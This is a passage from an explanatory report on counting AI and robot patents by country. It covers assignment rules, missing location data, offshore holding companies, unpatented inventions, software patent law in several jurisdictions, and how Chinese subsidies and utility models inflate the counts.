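The earliest-grant rule assigns three inventions to the United States even though only half of one team lived there, so it is a poor guide to where AI researchers work. The first-filing rule comes closer in this example, but it still assigns the Korean invention to the United States. For an analyst studying who controls the technology, applicant location is a better starting point. An analyst studying markets needs to look at every office where companies seek protection, not just the first.

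China's total is three under both the first-filing and inventor-location rules, but for different reasons. The first-filing rule counts the Beijing invention towards China because the American company filed there first, while the inventor-location rule counts it because the team lived there. If the company filed first in the United States instead, only the first-filing total would change.

### Why the most-cited patent is often American

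Choosing the most-cited member of a patent family probably favours the US office. Roberge explains that American patents cite much more prior work than patents elsewhere, and that patents may tend to cite others from the same office. An invention with an American patent therefore has a good chance of collecting more citations there than in its home country.

Suppose a Japanese company patents a robot in Japan and the United States, and ten later inventions in each country build on it. Eight of the American patents cite the company's American patent, but only three of the Japanese ones cite its Japanese patent. The patent family counts towards the United States, although the company and its engineers are Japanese and the invention was equally influential in both countries.

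Guidetti and colleagues' fallback has a similar effect, because the family member with the longest list of earlier patents will often be the American one.

In the five-invention example, the Korean, Beijing and German inventions could all count towards the United States under this rule. The Hangzhou invention could too, if the firm later patented it in the United States. The United States would then have four inventions and China one, a larger American lead than under any rule in the table.

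The rule can't reassign inventions that are patented in only one country. It therefore assigns a Chinese university's domestic patent to China, but it may assign Japanese, Korean and European inventions to the United States. The size of the bias depends on how many of a country's companies also file in the United States.

### AI and robots by office and by owner

For core AI, the two sets of figures from Guidetti and colleagues differ somewhat. When patents are counted by filing authority, no region dominated in the early years. The American share grew from the early 2000s and China's rose sharply from the mid-2010s, so patents were increasingly concentrated in those two countries by 2018.

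When patents are assigned by applicant location, Japan had a sizeable share at first, and the United States then held the largest share through the late 1990s and 2000s. China's share also rose sharply from the mid-2010s, but the paper describes this as narrowing the gap with the United States, so American applicants still seem to have been ahead in 2018.

Japanese companies that patented abroad could explain part of the difference in the early years. If their American patents were cited more than their Japanese ones, the families would count towards the United States by filing authority and towards Japan by applicant location.

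Japan's share of traditional robot patents fell and China's rose, whether patents are assigned by filing authority or by applicant location. By filing authority, Japan had the largest share in the 1980s, and China overtook every other region during the 2010s. By applicant location, Japan and Europe both had large shares in the early years. The United States stayed in the middle, and China's gains offset most of Japan's decline.

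China's share of patents for AI-enhanced robots rose sharply during the 2010s, whether patents are assigned by filing authority or by applicant location. The American share changed relatively little by filing authority and grew modestly by applicant location.

China's rise in robot patents therefore appears whether analysts assign patents by filing office or by the owner's location. The comparison between the two methods is less clear for core AI. Neither set of figures uses inventor location, so the comparison also can't show how much of the research took place in each country.

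### Splitting patents between countries

Assigning patents by inventor location requires a rule for teams with inventors in more than one country. Full counting credits each of those countries with one patent. Fractional counting divides one patent among them.

In Roberge's example, a patent has two inventors in the United States and one in Canada. Full counting credits each country with one patent, while fractional counting credits the United States with two-thirds of a patent and Canada with one-third.

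Fractional and full counting also work for applicants. If Microsoft, IBM and Siemens jointly own a patent, fractional counting credits two-thirds of it to the United States and one-third to Germany, while full counting credits one whole patent to each country.

In the five-invention example, full counting would give the United States and Germany one invention each instead of 0.5, so the country totals would add up to six. Fractional counting avoids this and is normally the better choice for calculating national shares.

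Full counting is better than fractional counting for measuring how often a country's researchers take part in AI inventions. If a small country has one of the four inventors on each of 100 patents, it receives 100 patents under full counting and 25 under fractional counting. The fractional count is closer to its researchers' share of the work.

Fractions can still be a poor measure of each person's contribution. The patent doesn't record who had the main idea or did most of the work, so every inventor gets an equal share. If one person in Switzerland made the breakthrough and nine people in India helped turn it into a product, India would receive 90 percent of the patent.

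Under full counting, adding national totals can also count a patent more than once in the total for a group of countries. If inventors in France and Croatia share a patent, each country receives a count of one, but the European Union should receive only one, not two.

Even when patents are counted by inventor location, data from a single patent office don't represent innovation worldwide. Roberge notes that US patent data tend to overstate innovation in countries close to the US market, such as Canada and Mexico, compared with countries in Europe and Asia. Inventors in nearby countries are more likely to seek US patents. His team therefore uses patent families from many offices for international comparisons.

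### Filling in missing countries

PATSTAT often lacks the applicant's country, especially for patents from China, South Korea and Japan. Removing those records could distort a comparison between countries. Suppose country A has 600 AI patents and country B has 400, but the database lacks a location for 170 of A's patents. Removing them reduces A's share from 60 to 52 percent.

Guidetti and colleagues looked up the missing applicants one by one in Espacenet, the EPO's public search service. They kept only applicants whose country they could confirm, which made the sample slightly smaller. If the discarded patents were disproportionately Chinese, the figures by applicant location would understate China's share. As an alternative, they note that assuming a Chinese applicant for patents filed only in China would be correct about 99.9 percent of the time.

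Even in ORBIS, a commercial company database, Santarlasci and colleagues found no applicant information for around 17 percent of AI patents. Their country totals are therefore incomplete, and the national shares could be wrong if applicant information is missing more often for some countries than for others.

Roberge uses a method developed by de Rassenfosse and other researchers to estimate missing inventor locations. It takes the first location available in this order:

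1. The inventors on the priority filing
2. The inventors on other patents in the family
3. The applicants on the priority filing or, failing that, elsewhere in the family
4. The country of the patent office

Using other filings in the same patent family first is sensible because they describe the same invention and usually name the same people. For example, a Japanese record might omit the inventors' addresses while the American patent includes them.

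Using the applicant's location is riskier because companies often do research abroad. If the inventor data were missing for the Beijing and Hangzhou inventions in the earlier example, this method would assign them to the United States and the Cayman Islands. The American total would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, and China's would fall from 3 to 1.

The last step treats the filing country as the origin of any invention that has no other information about where it came from. This works well for offices that receive most of their applications from residents. It is less reliable for offices with many foreign applicants, although those applicants often have patents in their home countries that supply the missing information at an earlier step.

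Suppose 1,000 patent families have no recorded location and were filed at only one office. If 950 came from local inventors, assigning all 1,000 to the office's country would overstate its total by 50. Leaving them all out would understate it by 950, a much larger error.

Roberge says this method can assign individual patents to the wrong country but considers it quite precise for large counts. That is reasonable for a country's total, since most inventors work in the same country as their employer. The errors could matter more in a study of multinational research laboratories, where the inventor and applicant are often in different countries. Researchers should therefore report how many locations came from each step and check whether the result changes when they exclude locations from the last two steps.

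### Patents owned by holding companies

Applicant location can mislead because a company may register in a country where it does little or no research. One reason to do this is to reduce tax. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit in a country with a tax rate of 25 percent. If it pays $40 million in royalties to a subsidiary that owns its patents in a country with a 5 percent rate, its total tax falls from $25 million to $17 million. A count by applicant location then assigns the patents to the low-tax country.

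Companies also use foreign holding companies to raise money from international investors. Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, as are the parents of Tencent and Baidu.

Santarlasci and colleagues counted AI patents by the applicant's country and also by the country of its parent company. They defined a parent as a company with a controlling share of at least 50.01 percent. The table shows some of the differences between the two counts for patents granted from 2010 to 2023.

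| Country or territory | By applicant | By parent company |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 1,753 | 11,862 |
| British Virgin Islands | 37 | 1,746 |
| Hong Kong | 1,044 | 3,215 |
| Germany | 6,971 | 7,530 |
| Luxembourg | 94 | 228 |

Counting by parent company moves the Cayman Islands from 11th place to fifth, ahead of Germany. For many patents, this method gives a worse idea of who controls the technology, because it assigns them to the country where the parent company is registered rather than the one where the company is run.

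Counting patents by the parent company's location instead of the applicant's raises the Cayman Islands' total by 10,109 and lowers China's by 12,785. Most of the additional Cayman patents probably belong to Chinese businesses. The Cayman Islands' AI patents also cover technical fields more similar to China's than to those of the United States, which is unusual among the leading countries in the study.

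The 37 Cayman applicants own 1,753 patents, an average of 47 each, with a standard deviation of 263. A spread that large is possible only if one applicant owns more than 80 percent of the patents. That applicant is most likely Alibaba, which has filed many patents in the name of its Cayman parent.

This can also give a misleading picture of national specialisation. Santarlasci and colleagues compare AI's share of each country's patents with its share worldwide. AI's share is 4.36 times the world figure in the Cayman Islands and 3.85 times in Barbados, where seven firms account for all 235 AI patents.

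Ireland scores even higher, at 4.52, and the paper describes it as having a strong AI focus. But Accenture, a global consulting company, owns 616 patents, equivalent to about half of Ireland's 1,186. Ireland's score may reflect where Accenture is registered more than it reflects AI research in Ireland.

Inventor location avoids most of this problem. If inventor data are unavailable, an analyst can assign the largest companies to the country of their operational headquarters and show how much this changes the result. Reassigning Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to China would be reasonable for a study of who runs AI companies, but it would still miss research those companies do in other countries.

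### Offices and territories that need separate treatment

Office-based rules can leave European companies' patents out of their national totals. In the CSET series, a German firm's patent counts towards the EPO if the firm files there first, and towards Germany if it files first at the German national office. If more German firms filed first at the EPO, German patenting would appear to decline. Combining the EPO and national offices into one European total avoids this, provided that each patent family counts only once.

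Stanford HAI lists the EPO and WIPO alongside countries in its comparison of technical fields. WIPO handles international applications but doesn't grant patents, so no family's earliest grant should come from it. Its inclusion suggests that some records contain errors or that Stanford HAI assigned some families in another way.

The treatment of territories can also change a ranking. Santarlasci and colleagues list Hong Kong separately from mainland China, and their count by parent company splits it into two entries, "Hong Kong" with 2,867 patents and "Hong Kong SAR, China" with 348. These have to be added together to get the total of 3,215 in the table above.

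Puerto Rico's classification in the *Science and Engineering Indicators* has changed more than once. The 2022 edition placed it in Central America and the Caribbean, while the 2026 edition includes it in the United States, according to Roberge. Many of the original records list the United States as the country and Puerto Rico in the state field. The effect on AI patent counts is small, but someone comparing editions could mistake the reclassification for a change in innovation.

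### Why Luxembourg ranks second

According to Stanford HAI, Luxembourg had 12.25 granted AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, second in the world behind South Korea and well ahead of China and the United States. Luxembourg has roughly 670,000 inhabitants, so this rate corresponds to only about 82 patents.

Luxembourg's companies probably don't own most of the 82 patents from 2024. Santarlasci and colleagues, who used an earlier edition of the same AI patent data, found only 94 patents with applicants in Luxembourg from 2010 to 2023, or 228 when they counted by parent company. Local companies' patenting would have to have risen sharply in 2024 to account for the 82.

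Switzerland shows the opposite pattern:

| | Luxembourg | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents assigned by earliest grant, 2024 | About 82 | About 19 |
| Average AI patents a year by applicant, 2010–23 | 7 | 83 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and AI patenting grew quickly. But growth can't explain why the Swiss figure is so much lower in the first row. Swiss companies often seek patents at the EPO or in the United States, and those offices may be the first to grant them. Switzerland came last of the 15 countries in Stanford HAI's chart of patents per person, but first in its chart of leading AI authors and inventors per person.

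Luxembourg's high rank is probably due to its patent system. Its national office grants patents without examining whether the invention is new, so it can grant them relatively quickly. If a foreign applicant files both in Luxembourg and at a slower office that examines applications fully, Luxembourg may issue the first grant. Under Stanford HAI's rule, the whole patent family then counts towards Luxembourg.

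Stanford HAI doesn't report who owns the patents, so the published figures can't be used to identify the foreign companies or universities responsible. Because the total is so small, one applicant could make a large difference. A university that obtained 30 patents in Luxembourg would add about 4.5 per 100,000 inhabitants to Luxembourg's rate, almost as much as the American rate of 4.68.

There are only about 82 patents, so an analyst could look up every applicant and inventor by hand. Until someone does, Luxembourg's second place is weak evidence that the country is a leading centre of AI research.

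## Judging what the count misses: secrecy, open publication and limits on software patents

Patent counts omit inventions that nobody patented, even if every AI patent is assigned to the right country. AI developers often have good reasons to keep a discovery secret or give it away, and the law prevents them from patenting some of their work. These gaps affect rankings because they differ in size across countries and companies.

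### Keeping methods secret

A company that finds a way to train a language model with half the usual computing power would have to describe the method publicly to patent it. Competitors could then copy it inside their own data centres, and the company would be unlikely to notice, because outsiders see only the finished model's answers. Keeping the method secret avoids this, although a competitor may discover it independently or hire someone who knows it. Training data are even less likely to appear in a patent count, because patent offices don't normally treat a collection of text or images as an invention.

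Secrecy has become normal among the leading AI developers. The AI Index Report by Stanford HAI covers 102 "notable" models from 2025. Developers released 81 of them without the training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. These figures don't measure how many inventions went unpatented, because a company can patent a method and still keep its code private.

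### Publishing instead of patenting

AI researchers also publish a great deal. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), an earlier version of the AI Index's first chapter, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024, roughly twice the number of AI patents granted that year. The comparison is rough because many of these papers contain nothing patentable.

Publishing first can also rule out a patent, because an invention must be new when the applicant files. US law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, but European law has almost no such grace period, so a team that posts its paper first will usually lose the chance of a European patent. Google avoided this problem by applying for a patent on the Transformer twenty days before its paper appeared.

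Some companies publish their inventions so that nobody else can patent them. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, call this "defensive publication". Firms they interviewed published parts of an invention and kept the rest secret, which left them free to use the invention.

AI companies appear to have become less open. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though the 2024 list could still change as citations accumulate. If companies are keeping secret what they once would have published, counting papers as well as patents will capture less and less of what they invent.

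### Asking companies what they patent

Patent records can't show what share of inventions companies patent, so economists have asked the companies. In 1994 Cohen and colleagues sent questionnaires to the managers of 3,240 research laboratories in US manufacturing and received 1,478 replies. Their main analysis left out the smallest businesses and used 1,165 of the replies. *What Percentage of Innovations Are Patented?* (Arundel and Kabla, 1998) uses a 1993 survey of 604 of Europe's largest industrial firms.

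| Survey | Product innovations for which firms sought patents | Process innovations for which firms sought patents |
|---|---|---|
| Arundel and Kabla, Europe | 36% | 25% |
| Cohen and colleagues, United States | 49% | 31% |

The European average is weighted by sales and the American one by research budget, so both give more weight to larger firms. They also hide wide differences between industries. In Europe, the rate for new products ranged from 8 percent in textiles to 79 percent in pharmaceuticals. In the United States, drug companies sought patents on more than two-thirds of their new products, while steel and food companies did so for fewer than 15 percent.

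The figures for processes are probably more relevant to much of AI, since a training method is a process. A chatbot is a service, and companies seem to patent services even less. *Measuring Innovation and the Propensity to Patent* reports average patenting rates of 7.6 percent for processes and 9.6 percent for services, based on later surveys from Belgium, Norway and Germany. These surveys cover a wider range of companies than the two in the table, which may explain part of the gap.

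The American rates alone could distort a comparison. Suppose companies in country A develop 1,000 AI products, such as medical scanners, and companies in country B develop 1,000 training methods. At those rates, if each patented innovation produces one patent family, A will have 490 families and B 310. A will appear to be 58 percent ahead, although both countries developed the same number of innovations.

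Cohen and colleagues also asked what protected companies' profits from their inventions. Managers said that secrecy and being first to market were each effective for just over half of their new products. Patents ranked last among the main methods, and secrecy was clearly the most effective for new processes. The most common reason managers gave for not patenting a recent invention was that competitors could legally design around the patent. For 24 percent, the main reason was that an application would reveal too much. One researcher at a chemical company said the firm thought twice about patenting a process if it would be difficult to police, and AI training methods are also difficult to police.

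These surveys are old and cover only industrial firms. In *Innovation and Appropriability*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023) used a US Census Bureau survey that reached more than 40,000 firms a year from 2008 to 2015, including software companies. About two-thirds of the firms surveyed said ordinary invention patents were not important to them. The survey deliberately oversampled companies that do research. When the results are weighted to represent all American firms with at least five employees, the figure is around 95 percent.

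Companies with patents perform more than 90 percent of US research and development, but they may leave most of their inventions unpatented. A company needs only a few patents to belong to that group, so the 90 percent figure is little help in judging how much invention a patent count captures.

High-technology firms, including those in software and life sciences, valued patents more than other firms did. They also valued trade secrets and copyright more, so the finding doesn't mean that software companies preferred patents to secrecy. The survey ended years before ChatGPT and did not separate out AI companies, so the present rate for AI is unknown.

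Firms in the largest size group rated patents about three times as important as firms in the smallest group did. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that differences in industry, age and research spending did not easily explain the gap. Two countries with equally inventive AI companies could therefore have very different patent counts if one has a few large firms and the other has many start-ups.

Managers in Japan answered the same questions at about the same time as the American survey and rated patents among the most effective forms of protection and secrecy as the least effective of the main ones, according to Cohen and colleagues. American managers ranked the two in nearly the opposite order. This is some of the most direct evidence that the propensity to patent varies between countries, and it suggests that patent counts from that period made Japan look more inventive relative to the United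 States than it was.

### The American test for software patents

Patent law generally excludes abstract ideas and pure mathematics, and AI inventions are often close to both. The American rule comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as a middleman to reduce the risk that one party to a trade fails to pay. Examiners and judges now ask whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea. If so, they ask whether the claim adds significantly more than an instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer.

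*Adjusting to Alice* (2020), a study by USPTO economists, compared 33 areas of technology that the Alice ruling affected with areas that it did not. In the 18 months after the ruling, the chance that an examiner's first decision rejected an application as ineligible rose by 31 percent in the affected areas. In January 2019 the USPTO told examiners to accept a claim that puts an abstract idea to a practical use, and within a year the chance of such a rejection had fallen by 25 percent.

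Applicants can amend their claims after a first rejection, so the number of grants probably changed by less than this. But the study could not include inventions that companies no longer tried to patent. It does show that a change of instructions inside one office can affect AI grants within a year, even if companies invent at the same rate.

Two decisions in 2025 again shifted the limits on software patents. *Recentive v. Fox* concerned the use of machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. The federal appeals court for patents ruled that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a USPTO panel reversed the rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. The panel treated this as an improvement to how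 the model itself works. The USPTO made the decision binding on its examiners and, in December 2025, told them how to apply it.

Together the decisions favour companies that improve AI techniques over companies that apply known techniques in a new business. If examiners become more lenient because of *Desjardins*, American AI patent grants will rise in the next few years for reasons unrelated to the amount of invention.

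### Europe, Britain and China

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". An applicant can get past this exclusion by claiming a computer that runs the program. The test for inventiveness is harder to pass because the European Patent Office considers only the features that help to solve a technical problem. Under the office's guidelines, using a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor serves a technical purpose, but sorting documents by their wording alone does not.

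This rule also encourages applicants to present an AI method as part of a heart monitor or other machine, so a search limited to G06N is more likely to miss the patent.

British courts used a stricter test for many years. The UK Supreme Court abandoned it in February 2026 and moved close to the EPO's approach in *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents*, a case about a neural network that recommends music. More British applications should now get past the exclusion for computer programs, although they must still be inventive. Any effect on grants will take years to appear.

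China's patent office requires a technical solution to a technical problem. Its guidelines accept an AI algorithm that is applied to a technical task or that makes a computer work better, for example by processing data faster or using less storage. The version in force since January 2026 requires applicants to describe the structure and training of a new model in enough detail for others to reproduce it. That version also gives an example in which a method for counting ships in images is not inventive because an earlier method already counted fruit on trees in the same way. The result is similar to the one in *Recentive*, but the legal grounds are different.

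One office can therefore grant a patent on an invention that another office refuses. This affects counts of grants at a single office more than counts of published applications or of patent families with at least one grant. But no count includes inventions whose owners never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Patents compared with notable models

Lists of AI models offer a partial check on patent counts, because they can include models whose developers have no patents. Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models for reasons such as state-of-the-art advances, historical importance or high citation counts.

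For 2025, the earlier version of Stanford HAI's chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, based on Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026. The revised report and the chapter's web page give 59 and 35, based on data from 22 April. The later figures are better to cite, along with their date, because Epoch AI keeps adding both new and older models.

The American count rose by nine while the total rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, so new entries alone don't explain the change. Unless Epoch AI also removed some models, at least two that were already on the list must have gained an American affiliation. American models outnumbered Chinese ones by about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

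| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 2 |
| Share of all 102 notable models | 58% | 34% | 2% |

(For anyone who needs the number of American patents, the text of the AI Index gives 15,290, but its chart gives 15,920. The second figure fits the 12.1 percent share, so the text has probably swapped two digits.)

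China has about six times as many patents as the United States, yet the United States has more notable models. Unpatented inventions explain only part of this difference. The patents were granted in 2024, often for inventions several years old, whereas the models are from 2025. Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the office that first granted it, but counts each model for every country where its authors' institutions are based. China's government has also encouraged its companies and universities to file patents.

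The contrast between model releases and patent counts is clearer for individual companies. Anthropic released seven of the notable models of 2025, about 7 percent of the total. *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), by the patent consultancy Lumenci, counts 61 patents in the company's name as of 23 September 2025, though this number may include applications. Even if all 61 were granted AI patents, they would equal less than 0.05 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 alone.

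Some of the 61 may not be Anthropic's own inventions. Lumenci reports that most were granted or published after 2021, which implies that a few are older. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months, so the older ones probably came from a previous owner.

OpenAI released 20 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation, and DeepSeek released four. OpenAI holds patents and has promised to use them only defensively. DeepSeek publishes the trained weights of its main models and papers describing them, so its work is visible without patents. Anyone counting these companies' patents needs to search for their legal names, such as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and for affiliates such as High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek.

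Some leading developers do appear in the patent data. Google came second with 14 models and is also among the largest owners of US AI patents. Patent counts seem to miss the newer laboratories most, so a country whose best AI research takes place in them will look weaker than it is.

SoftBank shows the opposite pattern. It owns more generative AI patent families than any other company, but it is not among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart of notable model releases in 2025. Its nearly 3,000 patent families are evidence of a large filing campaign but don't show that it was a leading developer of generative AI.

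### What patents record and model lists leave out

Model lists also have serious gaps. Epoch AI's list is hand-picked, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census of AI development. It would not normally include software that adjusts a wind turbine or helps a factory robot grip an unfamiliar part. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in wind power, yet the country does not appear in the chart of notable models.

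Counts of papers can miss the same work. The figure of 258,000 covers only computer science publications, so it may not include a paper on turbine control in an engineering journal. Many industrial engineers publish no papers. Their employers have more reason to seek patents, because a competitor can buy a robot or a scanner and take it apart, and the inventor can take apart the competitor's product to check for copying. Stanford HAI accordingly treats patents as a guide to applied innovation and commercial development. Patents are probably a better source than a list of models for a study of AI in manufacturing or medical devices.

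Inventions missing from the count also distort a trend within one country less than a comparison between countries. If companies in a country always patent 30 percent of their AI inventions, and the number of inventions doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the count doubles from 300 to 600. The growth rate is correct, but the count understates the country's inventions relative to those of a country whose companies patent a larger share.

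Patent counts give the correct growth rate only if the share of inventions that are patented stays the same. If that share falls from 30 to 20 percent while inventions double from 1,000 to 2,000, the count rises from 300 to 400, an increase of only 33 percent. Such shifts do happen. Cohen and colleagues found that by 1994 American managers rated secrecy and being first to market as the most effective ways to protect new products, whereas in a comparable survey from 1983 secrecy had ranked last among the main methods. The sharp fall in the release of training code since 2020 suggests that AI developers may also be moving toward secrecy. If so, recent patent counts understate the growth of AI invention most in the countries where those developers work, above all the United States.

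## Judging what inflates the count: subsidies, targets, utility models and office practice

Secrecy lowers a patent count, while subsidies, legal rules and company strategy can raise it. Suppose companies in countries A and B each make 1,000 AI inventions a year and would normally patent 500 of them. Country B's government then pays a bonus for every patent, so companies there patent 600 inventions. Its patent office favours narrow applications, so companies split each of these inventions into an average of 1.5 patents. Country B ends up with 900 patents and country A with 500, although both invented the same amount.

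### Subsidies for filing and bonuses for grants

For more than 20 years, China's local governments paid companies and individuals to patent. Dang and Motohashi report in *Patent statistics* that Shanghai started in 1999 and that 29 of 30 provinces had a scheme by 2007. Some provinces covered filing or examination fees, and applicants kept the money even if the examiner rejected the application. Others paid a bonus, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet, once the office granted the patent.

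Dang and Motohashi matched a national survey of industrial firms to Chinese patent records to measure how subsidies affected patenting. They had usable figures on research spending for 1,419 firms that applied for at least one patent between 1999 and 2008. They estimated how a firm's patenting depended on its research spending in the previous year, its size and industry, and the subsidies in its province. They then predicted how much firms would have patented without subsidies.

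By 2008, subsidies had raised a typical firm's applications by 23 percent and its grants by 26 percent. These figures come from a manuscript. In the abstract they published in 2015, Dang and Motohashi put the effect on patent counts at more than 30 percent. Large firms were more likely to report research spending, so the sample probably understates the effect on small firms. In 2012, Li had used provincial data to estimate a 60 percent rise in applications. Predicted patenting grew quickly even without subsidies because firms were spending more on research.

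The rise in grants is surprising, since examiners should reject weak applications. Dang and Motohashi looked for an explanation in a second set of 60,244 applications. Filing subsidies lowered the chance that an application led to a grant, but grant bonuses raised it. Companies also seem to have written narrower claims where they could earn a bonus. Dang and Motohashi measured narrowness by counting the nouns in the main claim, because each extra feature limits what a patent covers. A claim to "a robot with a camera" covers more machines than a claim to "a robot with a camera on its wrist and a rubber gripper", but an examiner is more likely to allow the second.

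The evidence for narrower claims is weaker than the evidence for higher counts. When Dang and Motohashi split the firms by ownership, the narrowing effect was statistically significant only for foreign-funded firms, whose patenting probably depended more on their headquarters than on a local bonus.

*Could government lead the way* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It used provincial data from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised several measures of patent quality as well as the number of patents. The effect on quality is therefore still unsettled, but both studies found that subsidies increased the count. Their data end before deep learning took off, so the results are only a rough guide to AI patents today.

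### Targets and tax breaks

Chinese universities, hospitals and companies have also used patent numbers to judge staff and projects, and some local governments set filing quotas. A researcher who needs a patent for a promotion has a reason to file even if nobody is likely to copy the invention. Fang and colleagues found that universities and state-owned companies play a larger part in AI patenting in China than in the United States, so such targets could affect Chinese AI patents more.

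Tax rules also encourage patenting. Under China's InnoCom programme, companies that qualify as high-tech pay corporate tax at 15 percent instead of the usual 25 percent, and owning patents helps them qualify. A company with taxable profits of 10 million yuan would save 1 million yuan a year, far more than any of the grant bonuses. It can also buy the patents it needs, which encourages other firms to produce cheap patents for sale.

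*Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* uses an economic model to estimate the cost of this trade. In the model, the programme lowers the average value of a patent by 321 yuan and total revenue from patents by about 42 percent. About half of the overall loss comes from patents moving to companies that want them mainly for the tax status. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the programme clearly gives companies an incentive to acquire patents for that status.

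### Utility models

Utility models, which have shorter terms and are examined more lightly than ordinary patents, have no equivalent in the United States. American "utility patents" are ordinary patents, despite the similar name.

Including utility models more than doubles the ratio of Chinese to American filings. Applicants in China filed about 1.9 million ordinary patent applications in 2025 and American applicants filed 489,766, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). That is a ratio of about 4 to 1. Chinese applicants also filed 2.64 million utility models at home, and adding them raises the ratio to about 9 to 1. Including utility models would change other countries' totals much less, since WIPO's *Patents highlights* attributes 97.8 percent of the world's utility model applications in 2024 to applicants in China.

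Utility models should affect counts more for robotics than for AI software. In China they protect the shape or structure of a product, so a company can use one for a new gripper or robot joint but not for a training method. Excluding utility models removes some useful mechanical inventions from the count, but including them makes it almost impossible to compare China fairly with the United States.

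A Chinese applicant can also file for an invention patent and a utility model on the same invention on the same day. The utility model is granted quickly and protects the product while the examiner considers the invention patent application. A count that includes both types records the invention twice. Grouping by family may not help, because neither application needs to claim priority from the other. GMT8 Press' *National Intellectual Property Administration* (2025) reports a change to the examination guidelines under which such applicants can get the invention patent only by giving up the utility model. However, the utility model will still be in the records.

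### China's campaign against low-quality filings

In January 2021, shortly after the USPTO had published a report on "non-market factors" in Chinese filings, CNIPA told local governments to stop paying for applications. Its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications* (2021) criticised those that "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". CNIPA's instructions included the following:

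- Local governments had to end all subsidies for applications by June 2021.
- Subsidies for granted patents could cover no more than half of the official fees and had to end before 2025.
- Local governments could no longer set filing quotas for companies, patent agencies or lower levels of government.
- CNIPA would deduct "abnormal" applications from its application statistics.

The last of these makes it harder to compare China's official totals from before and after the notice. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (January 2022) reported a further instruction to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year.

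Abnormal applications include near-identical filings, invented test results and inventions the applicant plainly lacked the means to develop. CNIPA identified 815,000 of them in 2021, or very roughly 15 percent of all filings, according to National Law Review's *Chinese Patent Office* (2021). By December, applicants had withdrawn 93.1 percent of the first three batches. CNIPA found another 597,000 in 2024, about 10 percent of that year's filings, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property Nation* (2025). These totals probably include utility models and designs, so they can't be used to estimate the share of AI patent applications that are abnormal.

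The subsidies seem to have outlasted the deadline in some places. In January 2026 CNIPA's deputy director, Rui Wenbiao, said the effort to eliminate them was still under way, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). Rui also said that nine government departments had barred using patent counts as a main criterion for judging staff, universities and companies. Seven months earlier, CNIPA was still pressing universities and hospitals to change their own rules, according to CCTV's *497万、8.4万、11.6万……专利审查从“统一节奏”向“精准供给”转变* (2025).

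China's government has also narrowed its national target for invention patents per 10,000 people to count only "high-value" ones. By the end of 2025, 43.1 percent of the mainland's valid invention patents counted as high-value, according to CNIPA's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit*. A patent can qualify just by belonging to a "strategic emerging industry", a group that includes AI, so the label does little to separate good AI patents from poor ones.

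### Filings and grants since the campaign

The table's figures cover all technologies and come from China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* and Wininger's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention patent applications | 1.83 million | 1.93 million | +5.4% |
| Invention patents granted | 1.04 million | 0.97 million | −7.0% |
| Utility model applications | 3.18 million | 2.65 million | −16.8% |
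| Utility models granted | 2.01 million | 1.46 million | −27.3% |

CNIPA gave no reason for the fall in grants. Wininger suggests two causes, the crackdown on abnormal applications and a new requirement that examiners reject utility models that obviously lack inventiveness. Either would explain why utility model grants fell most.

Applications for invention patents have held up much better. Chinese applicants filed 1.34 million at home in 2020 and 1.77 million in 2025. Applications rose 32 percent while governments were withdrawing subsidies, so subsidies can't have been the only reason for them. But the increase doesn't show that all of the applications were for worthwhile inventions, because the high-tech tax rate remained and some institutions kept their patent targets.

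### Splitting one invention into several patents

Some patent systems encourage applicants to split an invention across several applications. Counting patent families, as Roberge does, corrects for this only if the applications share a priority. If a company files separate first applications for a robot hand's fingers, motor and sensor, they form three families.

Until 1988, Japanese law made it difficult to include several independent claims in one application, so companies often applied for several narrow patents where an American company would have applied for one. In *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?*, Sakakibara and Branstetter (2001) found no evidence that the reform relaxing this rule led companies to do more research.

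In long time series of robot patents, narrow patents probably exaggerate Japan's early lead in traditional robots, and part of its later decline could come from companies putting more claims into each application.

China's rules now treat some of this behaviour as abnormal, including scattering related applications to avoid scrutiny and limiting a claim unnecessarily. Examiners may find it hard to prove that a limit is unnecessary, since applicants often have good reasons to write a narrow claim.

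### Defensive portfolios

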